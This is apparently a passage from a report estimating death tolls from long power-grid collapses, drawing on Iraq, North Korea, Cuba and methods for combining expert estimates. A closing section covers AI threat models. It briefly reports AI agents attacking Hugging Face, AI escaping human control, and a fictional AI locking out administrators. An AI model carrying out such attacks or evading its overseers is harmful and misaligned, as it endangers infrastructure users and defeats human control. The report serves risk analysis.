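108 per 1,000 × 22 million ≈ 2.4 million

Hansch's normal death rate of 20 per 1,000 looks high. Daponte's figures give a rate of about 6 for Iraq before the war, although Iraq had a younger population. If the normal rate were 7, Hansch's method would give about 800,000 deaths in a third of the country. Interviews with migrants tend to overstate deaths, because the people most likely to flee come from the worst-hit places and families.

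Government decisions made the famine much worse. The regime kept most of the remaining fuel for the army and sharply cut rations in the north-eastern provinces. According to Natsios, one region received no food deliveries for two and a half years. Farmers began hoarding grain when the government cut their rations too. Ration cards were valid only in a person's home town, so people who left to look for food lost their rations. China sent over a million tons of food, and the United States and the World Food Program sent several million more, but this aid was largest in 1998, after deaths had peaked.

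The highest death rate in these interviews was 56 per 1,000 in 1997. If the normal rate was 7, the famine killed about 5 percent of people in the areas covered that year. Americans would start a blackout with stored grain that North Koreans lacked. But North Korea shows that a government with some fuel, some food and a working army can still leave whole provinces to starve.

### Cuba's "Special Period"

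Cuba lost its Soviet supplies at about the same time. According to Friedrichs, the CIA estimated that its fuel imports fell by 71 percent between 1989 and 1993. The most conservative estimate is that oil and electricity use fell by 20 percent over a slightly shorter period. Power cuts hit homes and factories without warning. Cuba's foreign trade shrank by 80 percent, and it had been importing about half its food, according to *Childhood Atopic Diseases and Early Life Circumstances*. The whole grid has failed several times since 2024, but for days rather than years.

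Food intake in two Cuban cities fell from 2,899 kilocalories a day in 1988 to 1,863 in 1993, according to *Lifestyle Risk Factors and Cardiovascular Disease in Cubans and Cuban Americans*. The 1993 figure is below the emergency ration of 2,100 used in the calorie budget for the United States. Vitamin deficiencies caused an epidemic of nerve damage that affected people's sight, and deaths from infectious diseases rose, but Friedrichs found no mass starvation. Deaths from heart disease fell sharply from 1997 to 2002, which some researchers link to the leaner years.

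None of these sources gives an excess-death total for Cuba, so the fraction of its people who died can only be a rough guess. One percent of its 11 million people would be 110,000 deaths, more than the country normally has in a year, and nothing in accounts of the period suggests a toll that large. If deaths had been a tenth above normal in each of the three worst years, there would have been about 22,000 extra deaths, or 0.2 percent of the population. This is an illustration, not an estimate, but a much higher figure would be hard to justify.

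Friedrichs gives most of the credit to ordinary Cubans. Extended families lived together and neighbours shared what they had. About 15 percent of farmers had kept their own plots or worked in private cooperatives, and they knew how to farm with little fuel or fertiliser. City dwellers planted vegetables on vacant land, and by the mid-1990s Havana had hundreds of gardening clubs. He also mentions the warm climate, tourism, money from relatives abroad and foreign aid. The government legalised parts of the informal economy and encouraged people to grow their own food. It also had a long-standing ration system and free health care, which probably helped keep a hungry population alive.

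Nobody can tell from one country which of these mattered most. Some would be hard to copy in the United States, where few people farm and many live far from their relatives. Rationing would be easier to copy if officials could still communicate and move food.

### What death fraction these cases suggest

| Case | Energy loss | Death fraction | Other causes of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Grid down early in the war; 68 percent of peak supply restored by late summer | 0.07 to 0.9 percent in a year | War, uprisings, sanctions |
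| North Korea, 1995–98 | Russian exports down 90 percent by 1993 | 1 to 5 percent over about four years; up to 17 percent on the highest claims | Floods, rationing by region, late aid |
| Cuba, early 1990s | Fuel imports down by as much as 71 percent | No count; perhaps 0.2 percent over three years | Loss of trade, US embargo |

North Korea and Cuba lost comparable amounts of fuel, yet the fraction of people who died was probably at least five times higher in North Korea. An analyst therefore can't closely predict a death toll from the energy loss alone. How the government shares out what remains seems to matter at least as much.

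These cases support an estimate of between 0.1 percent and a few percent of the population dying in a long but partial loss of energy. The yearly figure scaled up from Hurricane Maria, 0.27 percent, is within that range. Iraq is a partial check on Pry's edge effect, because sanctions kept out much of the help that a disaster zone normally gets. Daponte's estimate for Iraq is only about twice the Maria figure, and some of those deaths came from the aftermath of the fighting and from the sanctions.

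None of the three countries lost all its electricity and fuel at once, and none of their governments stopped functioning nationwide. A sudden and complete collapse could be worse than anything in the table, so these cases can't rule out a death fraction of 10 or 20 percent. But anyone who proposes 90 percent has the burden of proof, because that is more than five times the highest claim for North Korea and about 18 times the top of Goodkind and West's range.

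### How disputed death counts changed

The most famous death estimates from Iraq came after 1991, in the dispute about sanctions. In 1995 researchers working with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization surveyed Baghdad, using field staff from Saddam Hussein's government, and suggested that sanctions had killed 567,000 children. One of the researchers later went back with outside interviewers and corrected the findings, but few people noticed. Many families did not confirm the deaths they had reported, and some of the "child deaths" were actually miscarriages or stillbirths.

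A much larger survey by Unicef in 1999 seemed to settle the matter. It covered 24,000 households in the centre and south, where the government again supplied the interviewers, and found that child mortality had more than doubled. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died from 1991 to 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. An independent panel checked the survey and found no problems.

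Doubts began after the invasion of 2003, when officials found a 1997 census that suggested lower child mortality. The organisers of the 2004 survey were so surprised by their low numbers that they sent interviewers back to every household, but the rate was still low. The three later surveys all put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 per 1,000 births, about a third of the Unicef figure. Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had rigged the 1999 survey to get sanctions lifted, but they could not establish whether it did so during the interviews or during data entry.

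They call the deception "beyond doubt", which is a little strong because their evidence is a comparison of surveys, not a confession or altered forms. In *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, the advocacy group GICJ attacked their article. But the later surveys had different organisers and agree closely, and the participating governments had no obvious reason to hide deaths under Saddam Hussein.

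An estimate can have a narrow statistical interval and still rest on bad data. Using the Unicef survey, Blacker and colleagues estimated with 95 percent certainty that between 380,000 and 480,000 children had died, according to *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*. A team led by Mason estimated no more than 68,000 deaths for a slightly shorter period.

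Daponte's first estimate at the Census Bureau was 158,000 Iraqi deaths from the 1991 Gulf War and its aftermath. Her supervisors replaced it with a lower one, and she was told that she was losing her job. Her 1993 paper, which Greenpeace funded, raised the total to 205,500. Her estimate of civilians killed directly fell from 13,000 to 3,500, while her estimate of deaths from disease and damaged infrastructure rose from 70,000 to 111,000. If the later surveys are right, the 111,000 figure was too high.

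The highest death estimates for North Korea came from people trying to raise the alarm, and the lowest came from the government, which had a failure to hide. Demographers' estimates later fell steadily, to 500,000 to 600,000 after the 2008 census and then to 240,000 to 420,000, so the official figure of 220,000 now looks less implausible than it once did. However, the North Korean government conducted both censuses, and if it hid deaths in one, it could have hidden them in the other.

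Motive is therefore a useful clue to which way a count might be wrong, but it can't replace a second count by people with no stake in the result. That second count may take ten years or more, and people may keep citing the old number afterward. In 2009 the UN lowered its estimates of child mortality in Iraq, which helped raise its figure for life expectancy in 2000–2005 from 57 to 70 years. In January 2010 Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, cited the discredited child mortality rate to the Iraq Inquiry as evidence that the invasion had saved children's lives.

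## Turning contested figures into a range

Analysts who need a death toll this year can't wait for a better count, and no single figure in the grid debate is good enough to use alone. They can build a range from the estimates that exist, in this order:

1. Fix the scenario.
2. Group the estimates that share a source.
3. Grade each group by its method.
4. Assign a death fraction to each duration.
5. Combine the results.
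6. Change the inputs and see which ones move the total.

The order of these steps matters because someone who picks a death fraction first will tend to describe a blackout that fits it, and someone who combines estimates before grouping them by source will count the most-repeated source several times.

### Fix the scenario

A usable scenario specifies who loses power, whether anyone nearby still has it, how long the outage lasts and which deaths count. The worked case below is a grid collapse across the entire United States, which leaves 340 million people without power and no powered region to send help. It counts excess deaths inside the country during the first year. The probability of a collapse depends on its cause, so the calculation includes it only at the end.

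Estimates for other scenarios can still be useful if the analyst writes down what would have to change for them to apply. The Detroit heat-wave model, for example, covers a few days without power in hot weather, so it can help estimate deaths in a short national outage in July but is of little use for one in October.

### Count sources, not citations

Repeating the 90 percent figure in testimony, a novel and headlines adds no support to it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 1 percent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that an expert is twice as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. Each independent expert who makes it then doubles the odds:

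ten independent experts: 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so odds of 1,024 to 99, or 91 percent

one expert, cited ten times: odds of 2 to 99, or 2 percent

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that multiplying odds like this is correct only if the experts have separate evidence and started from the same probability. In their example, two experts start from even odds and each report 80 percent. The combined estimate should be 94 percent if their evidence is separate, but 80 percent if the second report repeats the evidence behind the first.

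Most real cases are in between. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent estimates a set of equally correlated ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and ten with a correlation of 1 are worth one. Nobody can measure the correlation between congressional witnesses, but the formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the apparent support. The same problem affects even forecasters who do their own work. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that five to ten forecasters give most of the benefit of a large survey.

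Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. Ransom, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, notes that a consensus is less meaningful if everyone relied on the same primary source. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared 40 expert panels with the true answers and found that agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. Experts who agreed with each other did better when the panel was right and worse when it was wrong.

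In the grid debate, the testimony, the novel and the news stories form one group. Kappenman's storm study and the Metatech physics in the EMP Commission's 2017 report form a second, and EPRI's three transformer studies form a third. The Hurricane Maria studies are harder to sort. Several teams used the same death records, but the household survey was separate, so the studies give at least two independent counts of deaths in Puerto Rico. Because they all cover the same blackout, they count as a single case when estimating how deadly long blackouts are in general.

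### Grade each group by its method

The grades below run from A, the strongest, to E. Each grade applies to a claim about a particular duration, because the same source can have different grades for different claims.

| Grade | Method | Example | Use in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths counted against a baseline, by more than one team | Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Sets the death fraction for outages of similar length, with outside help |
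| B | Deaths counted in a crisis that had other causes too | Iraq, North Korea | Gives a rough span for longer losses |
| C | A calculation that others can rerun, within the range of its data | Heat deaths in Atlanta and Detroit | Covers one cause of death |
| D | Expert judgement, or a calculation pushed far beyond its data | The National Research Council's regional range; heat deaths in Phoenix | Suggests an order of magnitude |
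| E | An inference from premises that fail when tested | The 90 percent figure | Gives a reason to consider an extreme outcome, but not its size |

It helps to ask whether past events could have shown a method to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, recommend this for risk estimates in general, by comparing any predictions a method makes about smaller and more common disasters with the record. The counts of excess deaths pass easily because they are the record. The carrying-capacity argument can't be tested this way because it gives a final population but no death toll for a week or a month without power.

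No formula converts grades into weights. Two people should grade the studies separately before anyone calculates a total, because people are tempted to find fault with whichever study gives the unwelcome answer. Ord and colleagues suggest going further by having one team try to assess the risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real, with the teams taking turns to criticise each other's work.

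### Assign death fractions by duration

The inputs in this worked case are invented, though the two smaller death fractions are close to those counted in real blackouts. The probabilities are for how long the power stays off after the national grid collapses, and they add up to 1. "Months" covers everything between two weeks and a year. The last row starts with the contested 90 percent.

| Duration | Probability | Death fraction | Deaths if it lasts this long | Probability × deaths |
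|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days to two weeks | 0.95 | 0.001 percent | 3,400 | 3,230 |
| Months | 0.045 | 0.1 percent | 340,000 | 15,300 |
| A year or more | 0.005 | 90 percent | 306 million | 1,530,000 |
| Expected deaths | | | | about 1.55 million |

Almost 99 percent of the expected deaths come from a row with a probability of one in 200. Lowering the death fraction in that row to 10 percent reduces the expected total to about 189,000, and lowering it to 1 percent reduces the total to about 36,000. The median is 3,400 in all three versions because 95 percent of the probability is in the first row.

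### Average the figures or their logarithms?

Suppose two engineers estimate the chance that a national collapse would last a year or more. One says 1 in 100 and the other says 1 in 100,000. The simplest way to combine the estimates is to average the probabilities, which gives about 0.5 percent, the figure in the worked case.

The main alternative is to average logarithms. The analyst converts each probability to odds, takes the logarithm, averages the logarithms and converts back. For two experts this is the same as taking the square root of the product of their odds:

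√(1/99 × 1/99,999) ≈ 1/3,146, or about 0.03 percent

With the 90 percent death fraction, the year-long row contributes 1.53 million expected deaths under averaging and about 97,000 under the logarithmic method. The gap is smaller for less extreme figures. If the experts say 10 percent and 1 percent, averaging gives 5.5 percent and the logarithmic method gives 3.2 percent. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example and argues for averaging.

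The best argument for the logarithmic method is that it gives more weight to very low probabilities. If the second engineer had said 1 in 10 million, the ordinary average would barely change, even though that engineer might know something important. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that the logarithmic method typically does better than ordinary averaging on real forecasts.

The logarithmic method is not necessarily better here. Tammet and colleagues show that the right method depends on how the estimates relate to each other. Averaging is exact when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies, and each estimate is weighted by the chance that its case is the real one. The logarithmic method is exact when, for example, two forecasters with separate evidence are both overconfident to a particular degree. In their simulated bets on alternative cases, using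 logarithms by mistake reduced the gains by only about 3 percent, so the choice rarely matters for everyday probabilities, but it matters a lot when the estimates differ a thousandfold.

The engineers in the grid debate mostly disagree about assumptions, such as whether a transformer fails at a given current or only after that current has lasted long enough. These assumptions are closer to alternative cases, so averaging the estimates is the better default. The logarithmic method also gives zero if any expert says zero, so one overconfident expert can override everyone else's estimates.

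Expected deaths rise in proportion to the death fraction, so the right input is the probability-weighted average of the possible fractions. The invented example from earlier, with chances of 70, 25 and 5 percent for death fractions of 1, 10 and 90 percent, averages 7.7 percent, which makes the total here about 149,000 deaths. Averaging the logarithms with the same weights gives 2.2 percent and a total of about 56,000. The lower figure fairly describes a typical estimate, but it is not an expected value.

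A worse mistake is to average the ends of ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, give the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is outside both ranges. Likewise, ranges of 0.1 to 1 percent and 60 to 90 percent would average to about 30 to 46 percent. The analyst should instead keep both ranges, give each a probability, and accept that the combined distribution has two peaks.

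### Weight experts by their record

Averaging does not settle how much weight each expert should get. Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, which sets the weights by testing the experts.

Each expert answers a set of "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For each question, they give three numbers that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance, respectively, of falling below. Over 20 questions, about one true value should fall below a well-calibrated expert's lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would stray from this pattern at least as far as the expert being scored did. A second score rewards narrow ranges. An expert's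 weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cutoff.

Seed questions for a grid panel might cover how many customers a particular storm cut off, how long a utility took to replace a transformer, or how many excess deaths followed a past blackout. Neither Pry's figure nor the National Research Council's came from a panel like this.

The method has a good record, though Cooke and his co-workers produced much of the evidence. It scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the method's own scoring formula and the same questions that had set the weights. Cooke and colleagues later used 80 percent of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. The method beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies, still scored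 by its own formula.

Combining the experts' full distributions also improved point forecasts, which the scoring formula does not reward. Averaging only their middle estimates gave errors about 1.65 times as large as combining the full distributions with performance weights, though this comparison apparently used the same questions that had set the weights. Equal weights gave much of the same improvement, so an analyst with no seed questions for setting weights should still ask each expert for a range.

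The small number of seed questions is a weakness. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argued that ten questions are too few to judge calibration and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between experts would take 1,546 judgements. Seed questions are also often related. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that the 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If one unusual event affects several answers, a well-calibrated expert can get a very low score for missing that event. A grid panel whose seed questions all came from Hurricane Maria would have this problem.

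Testing experts helps most when some of them are unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) combined answers from several AI language models and found that the advantage of Cooke's weights became clearer when unreliable models were added. Reputation is a poor substitute for a test, even when a figure comes from a former CIA director. Cooke writes in Resources, the magazine of the research organisation Resources for the Future, that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

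All of this research tests experts on questions with known answers. Someone who is good at predicting how long a storm outage will last may be no better than anyone else at predicting a famine. There are also no known results from a year-long national blackout to use for a seed question.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues address a problem that weighting can't fix. When a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, it gives the chance only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The full probability is:

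P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the total chance of disaster is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues argue that whether an estimate is sound depends on the underlying theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. Models can fail even when experts understand the theory well. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Calculations can also be wrong. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in around 88 percent of working spreadsheets, which is a concern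 for anyone using one to estimate deaths from a grid collapse.

Applied to the grid, the theory of how a pulse heats transformers is probably the strongest part, and the model is weaker, because it has to choose the number of weapons and the transformer designs. Say the chances that each part is good enough are 99 percent for the theory, 90 percent for the model and 99 percent for the calculations:

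0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99 ≈ 0.88

If the model implied a one-in-a-million chance of a year-long blackout, and the chance were 0.005 if the argument was flawed, the combined probability would be:

0.88 × 0.000001 + 0.12 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0006

That is 600 times the model's answer. The result depends almost entirely on the 0.005, which is a guess, and Ord and colleagues admit this term is the hardest to estimate. If a second argument also had a 12 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed would be about 1.4 percent, but only if the two were independent. Two studies that start from the same electric field would share any error in it.

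The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note. The carrying-capacity argument needs all five of its premises. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. Suppose the death fraction is 90 percent when they hold and 2 percent on average when they don't:

0.03 × 90 percent + 0.97 × 2 percent ≈ 4.6 percent

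A 50 percent chance is too high for some of those premises, and the 2 percent also has to include the possibility that most people die for another reason, such as a complete failure of water supplies. The calculation is still a better use of the 90 percent figure than accepting or rejecting it outright.

### Change the inputs

This table repeats the worked case with different inputs for the year-long row. When that row's probability drops from 0.005 to 0.0005, the other 0.0045 moves to "months".

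| Death fraction in a year-long blackout | Expected deaths, probability 0.005 | Expected deaths, probability 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.55 million | 173,000 |
| 10 percent | 189,000 | 37,000 |
| 1 percent | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The highest total is about 70 times the lowest. An analyst who has reason to believe the bottom row should spend time on the shorter outages. For example, raising the death fraction for the shortest outages to the Texas rate of 0.006 percent would add about 16,000 deaths, which is large compared with 36,000 but trivial compared with 1.55 million. At a probability of 0.005, the year-long row contributes more than the other two combined once its death fraction passes about 1.1 percent. Above that fraction, the most useful research is on whether a national blackout could last a year, because that evidence is easier to improve than the evidence on how many people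 would die.

A fair summary of the 0.005 version would give a median of 3,400 deaths, a 1-in-20 chance of at least 340,000, and a 1-in-200 chance of between 3.4 million and 306 million. It would also give expected deaths of 36,000 to 1.55 million, with the whole spread due to the contested death fraction. All these figures assume a national collapse. If the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 a year, expected deaths would be 36 to 1,550 a year.

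### How much weight the extreme deserves

People who want to keep a heavy tail, meaning a substantial probability of extreme outcomes, can argue that deleting the year-long row assigns it a probability of zero, which no engineering study supports. The record is also least informative about the most extreme outcomes, because outside help arrived in every blackout that has a death count.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risks from AI, argues that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and contested, but that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is itself a choice. It compares AI risks with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had warned of danger without evidence from large statistical trials.

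The case for discounting starts from how easy it is to make up a small probability. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the philosophy blog Reflective Altruism, criticises arguments that assign a "nontrivial" chance to an extreme claim without new evidence and then rest their conclusion on the size of the stakes. According to the post, strong and implausible claims need extensive argument first. In the worked case, the 0.005 was only a guess, but including it gave an expected toll of 1.55 million deaths, compared with a median of 3,400.

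Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can control a decision by claiming a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply doesn't work for a year-long blackout with a probability of 0.0005. But the problem is less serious for a blackout, because it can't kill more people than the country contains. Raising the death fraction from 10 to 90 percent only multiplies the toll by nine, so a campaigner can't keep making up for a falling probability by claiming more deaths.

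*Fat Tails in Human Judgment* examined more than 169,000 estimates and forecasts and found that very large errors are much more common than the usual bell curve implies. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found the same in expert forecasts and concluded that averaging more single-number estimates can make the result worse. Because these findings are about errors in people's estimates, a wildly high death toll from a qualified person is not surprising, and is weaker evidence that the toll would be that high than it seems.

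The stronger case is for discounting the 90 percent figure but keeping the row for a year-long blackout. Ord and colleagues offer a useful test for which unlikely outcomes to keep. They dismiss the worry that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, because there is no plausible mechanism and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A year-long blackout does have a mechanism for mass death, through the early loss of water, fuel and transport workers, so the row should stay. Its death fraction should come from a range of outcomes that includes 90 percent as an unlikely possibility. Giving that possibility a probability of more than a few percent would require an explanation of what would stop grain and water from reaching nearly everyone for months.

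### Common errors

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Treating an upper bound as a best guess | "Up to" is in the source and missing from the model |
| Counting repeats as separate support | Several sources give the same round number, and their citations lead to one hearing |
| Combining the area from one study with the duration from another | No single study describes the resulting blackout |
| Applying a national death fraction to a region | The calculation has no term for help from outside |
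| Averaging the ends of ranges | The answer falls in a gap where no source has an estimate |
| Averaging logarithms to get expected deaths | The total is lower than the sum of the rows, or drops to zero when one expert says zero |
| Reporting only the median | The answer stays the same whether a year-long blackout kills 1 percent or 90 percent |
| Changing one probability and not the others | The duration probabilities no longer add up to 1 |
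| Leaving out the chance of a collapse | A toll in the millions appears as a yearly expectation |

Discounting twice for the same reason is hard to spot because the total still looks ordinary. Suppose an analyst lowers the probability of a year-long blackout because utilities would probably restore some power within months. The year-long scenario then covers only cases where they failed to do so. If the analyst also lowers the death fraction in that scenario because people would have some power, they have reduced the total twice for the same reason. Writing a reason next to each change to the inputs makes the repetition visible.

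## Using the figures in an AI threat model

An AI threat model sets out, step by step, how an AI system could contribute to a disaster, from the first attempt to the resulting harm. An attack on the grid is a common example, but most AI risk documents that mention the grid don't include a death toll. Companies' safety thresholds are so low that any serious estimate for a long national blackout exceeds them. The contested death fraction therefore matters mainly when a modeller ranks a grid attack against other threats.

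### Grid failure in AI risk documents

The widest official review of AI risk is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists "attacks on critical infrastructure", along with data breaches and ransomware, among the things AI can help malicious people do faster and on a larger scale. In a separate discussion of AI systems escaping human control, it gives energy grids as an example of a setting where a failure would be especially serious. Neither passage includes a death toll.

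Some of that review is out of date because it covers only evidence published before December 2025. It found no case of an AI system carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish without human help. In 2026, rogue OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks*. The newsletter warns that an AI able to attack critical infrastructure on its own could be a "new superweapon", with harm comparable to that of nuclear weapons. It gives no death toll in that passage, and the comparison could mean anything from one crude bomb in a city to a full-scale nuclear war.

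The most dramatic wording comes from Gladstone AI, a company that wrote *Defense in Depth*, an action plan for review by the US State Department. The plan's executive summary (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) warns of risks like those from weapons of mass destruction but does not mention the grid. ABC 17 News quotes a related Gladstone document, which warns that a simple command to "crash the North American electric grid" could get a response that would "prove catastrophically effective". The quoted passage gives no death toll or source. The action plan drew on conversations with more than 200 people over thirteen months, so it is expert judgement rather than a model. A disclaimer states that its views are not the State Department's.

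Other accounts are similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that automated attacks could set off "cascading failures across interconnected infrastructure". It cites a source, but the passage gives no number of deaths. For Axios' *The Big One* (2026), reporters asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several pointed to utilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is more restrained, noting that people don't usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic and that the harm from an attack depends on its target.

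None of these passages cites the 90 percent figure, so a modeller who wants a number for "catastrophic" has to find one elsewhere.

### From an attempt to a death toll

The chain for an AI-assisted attack looks like this:

expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance of success × people without power × death fraction for that duration

A full model repeats the sum for each size and length of blackout and adds up the results.

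AI could raise the first two terms by persuading more people that an attack is worth trying or by helping more of them succeed. It might also help attackers black out more of the grid or keep it down for longer. But it does not change the death fraction for a given blackout. If 30 million people lose power for ten days in January, the number who die depends on the cold, the fuel supply, the hospitals and the help they get. An attack that also disabled hospitals or water systems would be a separate scenario and need its own death fraction.

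Bengio and colleagues note that AI could also improve forecasting and emergency response, which might shorten a blackout. On balance, AI could therefore make a blackout longer or shorter, and a model that includes only its help to attackers will overstate the uplift.

If AI triples the number of attempts and changes nothing else, expected deaths triple whether the death fraction is 1 percent or 90 percent. A modeller who only wants to know the relative uplift can leave the death fraction out. This no longer works if AI also makes long blackouts more likely. In the previous section's worked case, raising the chance that a national collapse lasts a year from 0.0005 to 0.005 has these effects:

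1 percent death fraction: 22,000 → 36,000 expected deaths, or 1.6 times as many

90 percent death fraction: 173,000 → 1.55 million, or 9 times as many

So the 90 percent figure does most damage to a model when the modeller has also guessed that AI would lengthen the blackout.

The best public analysis of how large a cyberattack on the grid could be is GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which Matthew van der Merwe wrote in July 2026. (GovAI is the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.) Van der Merwe started from $100 billion of economic damage and worked out what it would take: a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. He calls this four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on record. A rough check with the 2015 attack in Ukraine, assuming 2.5 people per customer and three hours without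 power, agrees:

225,000 customers × 2.5 people × 3 hours ≈ 70,000 person-days

100 million people × 7 days = 700 million person-days, or 10,000 times as many

The 90 percent figure is based on a blackout that leaves 340 million people without power for a year. That is about 124 billion person-days without power, nearly 180 times as many as in van der Merwe's scenario.

He found that the main obstacle was organisation rather than any single technical problem, because attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. That obstacle may offer less protection as AI agents get better at long, complicated work. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of task agents can handle on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

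The first term also depends on more than ability. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside a war, so better tools might barely change the number of attempts. Less skilled attackers would gain more, but van der Merwe argues that an AI able to help them carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas.

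Duration is the hardest term to estimate. Johansmeyer (2025) argues that damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, and he found no significant civil unrest when he compared several blackouts. The lack of unrest counts against accounts like Pry's, in which social breakdown is one of the main causes of death, but it is weaker evidence about a national collapse, where there would be no edge effect.

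### Putting numbers on uplift

A team led by researchers at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, has tried to estimate uplift in cyberattacks directly. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine attack scenarios, each with the same four factors:

damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

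The team first estimated the risk from attacks involving little or no AI, based on past cases, threat intelligence and an expert's review. They then asked how each factor would change if AI systems could solve harder problems on two cybersecurity benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For one scenario, they used the Delphi method, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates in two rounds with a discussion in between. They also had language models act as experts to estimate many more factors than people had time for.

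Each estimate came with a range. A computer picked a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, multiplied the values together, and repeated this many times. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure. The team then pooled the results from all the experts, which is equivalent to averaging their probabilities, so a pessimist's high estimates still count.

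In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still for an AI that could reliably solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained most of the increase. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and the systems they considered the best available are now at least a year old.

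The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Most of the spread in the grid debate is likewise in the last term. The language models gave lower estimates of uplift and narrower ranges than the human experts did. The narrow ranges should not count for much, because copies of one model share their training and may be more like one expert than several.

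Murray and colleagues also separate three kinds of uplift, which fit the grid chain quite well:

| Kind of uplift | What changes | Term in the grid chain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | More attacks | Attempts per year |
| Efficacy | A better chance that each attack works | Chance of success |
| Target | Larger or better-defended victims | People without power |

None of these corresponds to the death fraction. The models measure harm in dollars, so anyone who wants deaths has to add that step.

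One shortcut is to scale up the harm from a past disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) does this for a fictional scenario in which an AI locks out administrators, and hospitals, ports and infrastructure slow drastically. It estimates the economic impact by calculating what Hurricanes Sandy and Maria would have cost if each had hit the whole United States. Earlier in this report, scaling Maria's deaths in the same way gave about 306,000 deaths. Both calculations include storm damage that a software failure would not cause, and both reflect help from outside the affected areas.

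### Safety thresholds

Companies and regulators often define the harm they want to prevent by a number of deaths or an amount of money. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy, sets a higher bar for "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

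To test a blackout against a threshold, divide the number of deaths in the threshold by the death fraction. The result is how many people would have to lose power. The table uses 2,000 deaths for "thousands":

| Death fraction | People without power for 50 deaths | People without power for 2,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 (about the rate in New York, 2003) | 5 million | 200 million |
| 6 per 100,000 (Texas, 2021) | 830,000 | 33 million |
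| 89 per 100,000 (Puerto Rico, 2017–18) | 56,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 percent | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| 90 percent | 56 | 2,200 |

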